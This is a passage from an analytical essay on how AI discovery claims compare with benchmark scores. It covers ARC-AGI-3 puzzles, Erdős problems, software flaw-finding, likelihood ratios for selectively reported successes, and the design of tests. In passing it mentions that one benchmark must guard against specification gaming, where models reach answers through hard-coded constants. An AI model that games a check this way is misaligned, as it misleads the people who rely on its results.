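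Beger and colleagues measured how common such rules are. They gave 480 test grids to three models, asked for a rule along with each answer, and classified the rules by hand. The models received the puzzles as digits and could run Python code. The human results come from an earlier experiment in which people saw pictures.

| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
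|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 19% |
| People | 73% | 7% |

o3 narrowly beat the human participants on accuracy alone. If we count only correct grids with the intended rule, o3 scores about 55%. The human score is between 54% and 68%, depending on how we count the 19% of rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. On this measure, o3 is barely ahead at best, and the humans probably did better.

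An unintended rule that fits all the evidence is arguably not wrong. Beger and colleagues agree, and add that in science a pattern people would not have thought of may be what researchers want. ARC's defence is that solvers should prefer the simplest rule built from basic notions such as objects and shapes. People do this without being told because they share those notions with the puzzle's author. The benchmark therefore partly tests whether a system generalises as a person would, which is a different ability from finding something no person would have found.

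These results have other limits. The models are now old, and people might also use numerical tricks if they saw digits. The classification required judgement, and four annotators who rated the same 192 rules agreed with one another about 85% of the time. A stated rule might differ from the method a model used, though o3's rule matched its own answer in 98% of these cases.

A score can also understate how well a model understands the puzzles. When o3 saw them as pictures, it produced the correct grid for only 29% of them but stated the intended rule for 40%. It often misread the grid's size or put an object in slightly the wrong place.

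More test grids per puzzle would make it easier to detect rules that give the right answer by luck. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a generator for such puzzles and used it to make 1,600 new ones, each with ten test grids. They tested only models that anyone can download. The best model solved 63.5% of the individual grids, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

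If a model either knew a puzzle's rule and applied it perfectly or failed every grid, the two figures would be the same. If each grid were an independent attempt with a 63.5% chance of success, the model would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. The result lies between these extremes, which suggests that the models had mastered some puzzles and had only partly reliable methods for many others. Careless errors could also explain much of the gap between the two figures, since a model that knows the rule but gets one grid in twenty wrong would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

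Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations grouped puzzles mainly by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring, removing or moving them. The benchmark's designers had sorted the same puzzles by ideas such as "inside and outside". The models had evidently learned abstractions that apply across many puzzles, but not the ones the benchmark was built around.

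## Comparing striking cases with benchmark scores

Every level a model fails in ARC-AGI-3 lowers its score. Reports of striking successes usually leave out failures, and how much this weakens them as evidence depends on the number of runs.

Suppose that a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a striking success on each run. If the runs are independent, 1,000 of them produce at least one success with probability

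1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 63%.

A reported success is therefore quite likely even from a system that almost always fails. To see what such a report is worth, compare a system with broad ability, which succeeds in 30% of its runs, with blind search, which succeeds in 0.1%. If a team makes n runs and reveals only that at least one succeeded, the report is more probable under broad ability by a factor of

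[1 − 0.7<sup>n</sup>] / [1 − 0.999<sup>n</sup>].

Statisticians call this factor a likelihood ratio.

| Number of runs | How strongly a reported success favours broad ability |
|---|---|
| 1, fixed in advance | 300 to 1 |
| 10 | 98 to 1 |
| 100 | 10.5 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 to 1 |

Someone who initially sees a 10% chance that a system has broad ability should raise that estimate to 97% if the system succeeds in a single run specified in advance, but only to 15% if a success is reported from 1,000 runs without the failures. If the full record showed only one success, it would all but rule out broad ability, which would produce about 300 successes in 1,000 runs.

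The result also depends heavily on how often blind search succeeds. Random inputs sometimes crash programs, but random typing would almost never produce a Lean proof of an open conjecture. If its chance were one in a trillion per run, a success among 1,000 runs would still favour broad ability over blind search by a billion to one. We could then reject blind search without counting attempts, but we would still need the count to learn whether the model can solve such problems regularly or only a few that happen to suit it.

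### When the number of attempts is public

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD is one of the better documented cases. Carlini and colleagues report the thousand runs, their total cost, and several dozen other findings from the search. They give similar figures for FFmpeg, a video library, where several hundred runs cost roughly $10,000. The perfect record of the 112 Firefox reports is less informative in this respect because it excludes runs in which the model reported nothing.

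In mathematics, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that the most impressive results have come from AI companies, which have disclosed little about their methods. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had solved ten open problems. Noam Brown, who now works at OpenAI, acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many. For the 722 manuscripts of October, outsiders do know that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems.

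Nobody can count all the attempts on Erdős problems, since anyone can try one and not report a failure. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Terence Tao describes the results as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

Reported costs can mislead in the same way. The cheapest successful attempts on the five Erdős problems that Astra solved for Epoch AI cost $1,586 in total, but Adamczewski and Bloom spent over $220,000 on all the attempts.

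### What a single verified case proves

Defenders of the striking cases can correctly reply that one verified success refutes the claim that no AI system can do something, however many failures came before it, but that claim is a very sweeping one.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) gives a template for claims about what AI can do: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some non-trivial success rate and at some level of quality. The claim is weaker or stronger depending on how each "some" is filled in. Tao thinks that mathematicians could largely carry on as before if even the weak versions were false, so a single checked proof is important. But one proof cannot establish a success rate, and people who cite a striking case as evidence of general problem-solving ability are usually claiming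 something about how often the system would succeed.

### The same models on both kinds of evidence

Three models have both striking successes and results on tests that count failures. The ARC-AGI-3 scores below come from the Standard harness.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | Striking success | Other test that counts failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 112 Firefox reports, all real bugs | Crashes at about 4% of 7,000 entry points |
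| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | A famous conjecture in graph theory, according to OpenAI | 0 of 68 Erdős problems |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Ten open problems announced by OpenAI | 2 of 68 Erdős problems |

Claude Opus 4.6 could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games in the same period in which Firefox's developers confirmed all 112 of its bug reports. However, the 112 covers only what the model reported, while the ARC-AGI-3 score covers everything it attempted. The 4% figure is a fairer comparison because it includes the failures. It may still understate the model's ability, since many entry points probably had no bug to find, whereas people had finished every game.

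A similar contrast in GPT-5.6 Sol puzzled OpenAI. The company said the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old question about whether every graph without a bridge has a collection of cycles that covers each edge exactly twice. It had also won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. Yet it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and solved none of Bloom's 68 problems.

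Astra did much better on the games than on the Erdős problems, as one would expect if difficulty for people were any guide.

### How much knowledge and a reliable evaluator explain

Prior knowledge could explain much of the contrast between Opus 4.6's results on Firefox and on ARC-AGI-3. A model that has learned from large amounts of code and many bug reports can use that knowledge on Firefox, while ARC-AGI-3 was designed to make such knowledge useless. Prior knowledge explains Astra's results less well. Mathematics has an enormous literature, and Astra could consult 476,000 papers during its attempts, but it failed on 66 of the 68 problems.

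*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) found that, on a related benchmark of easier conjectures, access to a collection of papers of the same size did not improve scores. This suggests that a lack of papers to read was not what limited the models. It doesn't show that knowledge is unimportant, because the models may already have learned the useful parts in training.

The perfect Firefox record is due to a reliable evaluator. But a reliable evaluator doesn't improve a model's ideas, and Astra failed on most of the Erdős problems even with Lean, one of the most reliable evaluators available.

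Lean also makes the task harder. An OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem with an 18-page written proof. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, according to Epoch AI, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. Astra's score may therefore greatly understate its mathematical ability.

### More tries help only on some problems

Different rules on repeated attempts probably account for part of the gap between Opus 4.6's results in security and in games. Anthropic could run its model on OpenBSD a thousand times and keep the best result, whereas ARC-AGI-3 penalises every wasted move. If replays were unlimited and unpenalised, a player could keep any sequence of moves that worked, because the games are deterministic, just as a bug hunter keeps any input that causes a crash.

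Adamczewski and Bloom had Astra attempt the problems repeatedly, at about eleven times the cost of the benchmark run, and the number solved rose from two to five. Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on those five problems and failed in all 172 attempts on 56 others.

If all 192 of these attempts had the same chance of success, about 7%, the probability that Astra would solve problem 74 in all six attempts would be less than one in a million. The attempts differed in budget and harness, but too little to explain this result. Astra was evidently reliable on a few problems and had little chance on most of the others, which fits neither the 30% system nor the blind search in the calculation above.

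*Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) reports a similar limitation in security. It tests whether models can find business-logic flaws, where a program runs normally but lets someone break its rules, for example by opening another customer's files. The main test allowed 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. In a further experiment, the researchers raised these limits on ten tasks. Of 160 scheduled runs, 8 succeeded, 131 failed and 21 were blocked, leaving seven of the ten tasks unsolved.

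Five of the eight successes finished within the original limits, so the larger budget can account for at most three. Astra refused all 20 of its runs on policy grounds, so it has no ranking in this experiment. Its refusals don't show whether it could have found the flaws.

### The harness matters most where memory does

Two memory features raised Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 score from 62.7% to 99.9% and nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games. Opus 4.6 had debuggers and other tools for its security work but only its own notes in the games, so some of its apparent weakness in games may come from poor note-keeping.

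Changing the harness had much less effect in other studies. Adamczewski found that more sophisticated agent loops did not improve performance on open conjectures. When Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code on research tasks in the harnesses made by each model's developer, the models became more consistent, but their best results and ranking hardly changed.

Information the models carried over from other tasks had a larger effect. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score by 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.017, enough to change the models' ranking. A comparison between a case report and a benchmark score should therefore include both the model used and what the system could remember.

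### Problem choice

*OEIS Open* has nearly the same rules as FrontierMath Erdős. It takes 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, and language models resolved 147 of them (30%) at $50 per attempt. At $200 per attempt, the best model resolved 44% of a random sample of 100. Astra resolved 3% of Bloom's conjectures at $300 per attempt.

The main difference is how people chose the problems. Bloom picked conjectures that he considered important and difficult. Adamczewski writes that the encyclopedia's conjectures are of uncertain significance, and that most have probably received little attention. An "open" problem may therefore be one that generations of specialists failed to solve or one that hardly anyone had tried. A company that works through a long list of problems and announces its successes will tend to announce solutions to the easier ones, even if it doesn't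 intend to. Tao told Quanta Magazine that current models are "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit".

Choosing which problems to give a model can be an important part of a discovery. One of Astra's ten announced results was the existence of non-sofic groups, infinite algebraic structures that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi passes on a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable then proved the same result in their ordinary chat interfaces, and concludes that the barrier is often just asking the right question. This is plausible, but a model that starts after an announcement may be able to look up the proof. Even if it can't, knowing that a solution exists is a considerable hint.

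The number of tries, the evaluator and prior knowledge are probably enough to explain how Opus 4.6 could find real bugs while failing at simple games. For Astra, the choice of problems seems to matter most, since ARC Prize selected games that untrained people could finish, while Bloom selected problems that nobody had solved.

### Whether puzzle scores predict discoveries

No published study seems to have correlated puzzle scores with real-world discoveries. Results from FrontierMath Erdős can't yet be used for this, because four of the first five models scored zero. Three OpenAI models have scores on both FrontierMath Erdős and ARC-AGI-3, and Astra came first on both. But even if the two rankings were unrelated, the same model would come first on both a third of the time.

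Models that rank high on one ordinary benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI compared models' rankings on different benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of these comparisons involve only a few models. Some also cover many years of progress, and a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test. Puzzle scores and discoveries would also correlate because both have risen over time. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would be more informative.

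Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single component accounts for about half the variation in benchmark scores. A single underlying ability may drive performance on many tasks, or the tasks may require separate abilities that developers all work on because customers want models that can do everything. The post slightly favors the second explanation because Claude models were unusually good at computer tasks but not at advanced mathematics. If that explanation is correct, a high puzzle score would predict discoveries only while developers trained their models for both.

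### What each kind of evidence controls

The next table covers the main kinds of evidence. The entries describe typical examples, and there are exceptions in every row.

| Kind of evidence | New to the designers | New to the human record | New relative to training data | Attempts counted | Human help limited | Real-world stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case reports from games and simulators | Yes, by their own account | Sometimes | Yes, for systems trained from scratch | Rarely | Rarely | Usually none |
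| Loophole tests for language models | Sometimes | Rarely | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Unknown flaws in real software | Yes, to its developers | Probably | Probably, for the exact flaw | Sometimes | Varies | High |
| Mathematical results announced by companies | Not recorded | Depends on a literature search | Unknown | Rarely | Unknown | High for mathematicians |
| Open problems with fixed budgets | Not recorded | Yes, for the full solution | Yes, for the full solution | Yes | Yes | Varies with the problem |
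| Studies of novelty rates | Not recorded | Judged against a collection | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Puzzle benchmarks | No, a solution is known | No | Exact task only | Yes | Yes | None |

The cases that best document designers' surprise seldom include how many attempts the system made, and tests that count attempts rarely have a record of what anyone expected. Researchers could collect both by asking specialists, before a test begins, to write down the approaches they consider promising, then comparing these with what the model does.

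### Tests that combine open problems with fixed conditions

FrontierMath Erdős already combines a real discovery with a complete count of attempts, but its score is imprecise. Two successes on 68 conjectures are compatible with a true success rate between about 0.4% and 10%. The benchmark may also shrink as solutions are published. Epoch AI points out that researchers can leave out conjectures solved before a later model's training data ends. Seventeen were solved by the end of October 2026, so only 51 might remain for a model trained on data through that date.

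Other benchmarks avoid Lean by asking for an object that a program can check, such as a graph or an algorithm. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems do not ask for such an object, and that sometimes no suitable object exists. One collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, estimates that 10% to 40% of its problems are unsolvable in the required form. Another, HorizonMath, has to guard against specification gaming, so it uses a language model to reject answers that reach the right number through a hard-coded constant.

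The First Proof project uses problems that mathematicians have solved but never put online. This guarantees that a solution exists and makes it very unlikely that a model has seen it. In the second round, thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems without knowing their source. Tao reports that seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one of the four systems. If the systems had been equally good and their successes independent, each would have needed to solve only about 26% of the problems to produce that result.

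*From Solvers to Research* describes a stricter proposal by the mathematician Peter Sarnak, which he calls the "AlphaZero Test". A theorem prover would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture, a statement about the size of certain whole numbers that Pierre Deligne proved in the 1970s. The prover would start from the elementary statement, without outside data or theory. This would be a better check that a solution is new relative to training data than any of the tests above, but only for one very hard problem. It would also exclude present language models, because they have learned from a great deal of outside data.

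In software security, *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) provides both striking cases and benchmark scores, almost by accident. Agents must trigger known flaws, but are told only the type of flaw and the files to examine. The grader runs each attack on three builds of the software. If the attack crashes a fully patched build, the agent may have found a different flaw. The benchmark runs uncovered two previously unknown flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and one in Firefox's engine that turned out to be a duplicate. Chrome's reward programme paid $20,000 for one of the V8 flaws. Such discoveries have real consequences, and the benchmark also records the failures in the runs that produced them.

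A better test could extend these designs. Researchers would choose 100 open problems in advance and ask specialists to record their expectations. They would then run each model ten times on each problem, give an ordinary search program the same budget, and publish every transcript. Each developer would need to keep a searchable copy of its model's training data so that outsiders could look for the source of an idea.

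Repeated runs matter because the same number of successes can have very different causes. Suppose a model succeeds in 30 of the 1,000 runs. If it has a 3% chance on every problem, its successes will be spread over about 26 problems, and it will rarely solve any of them more than twice. If it always solves three problems and has no chance on the rest, it will solve those three in all ten runs. At $300 per run, the test would cost at most $300,000 per model, not much more than Adamczewski and Bloom spent on their attempts with Astra.
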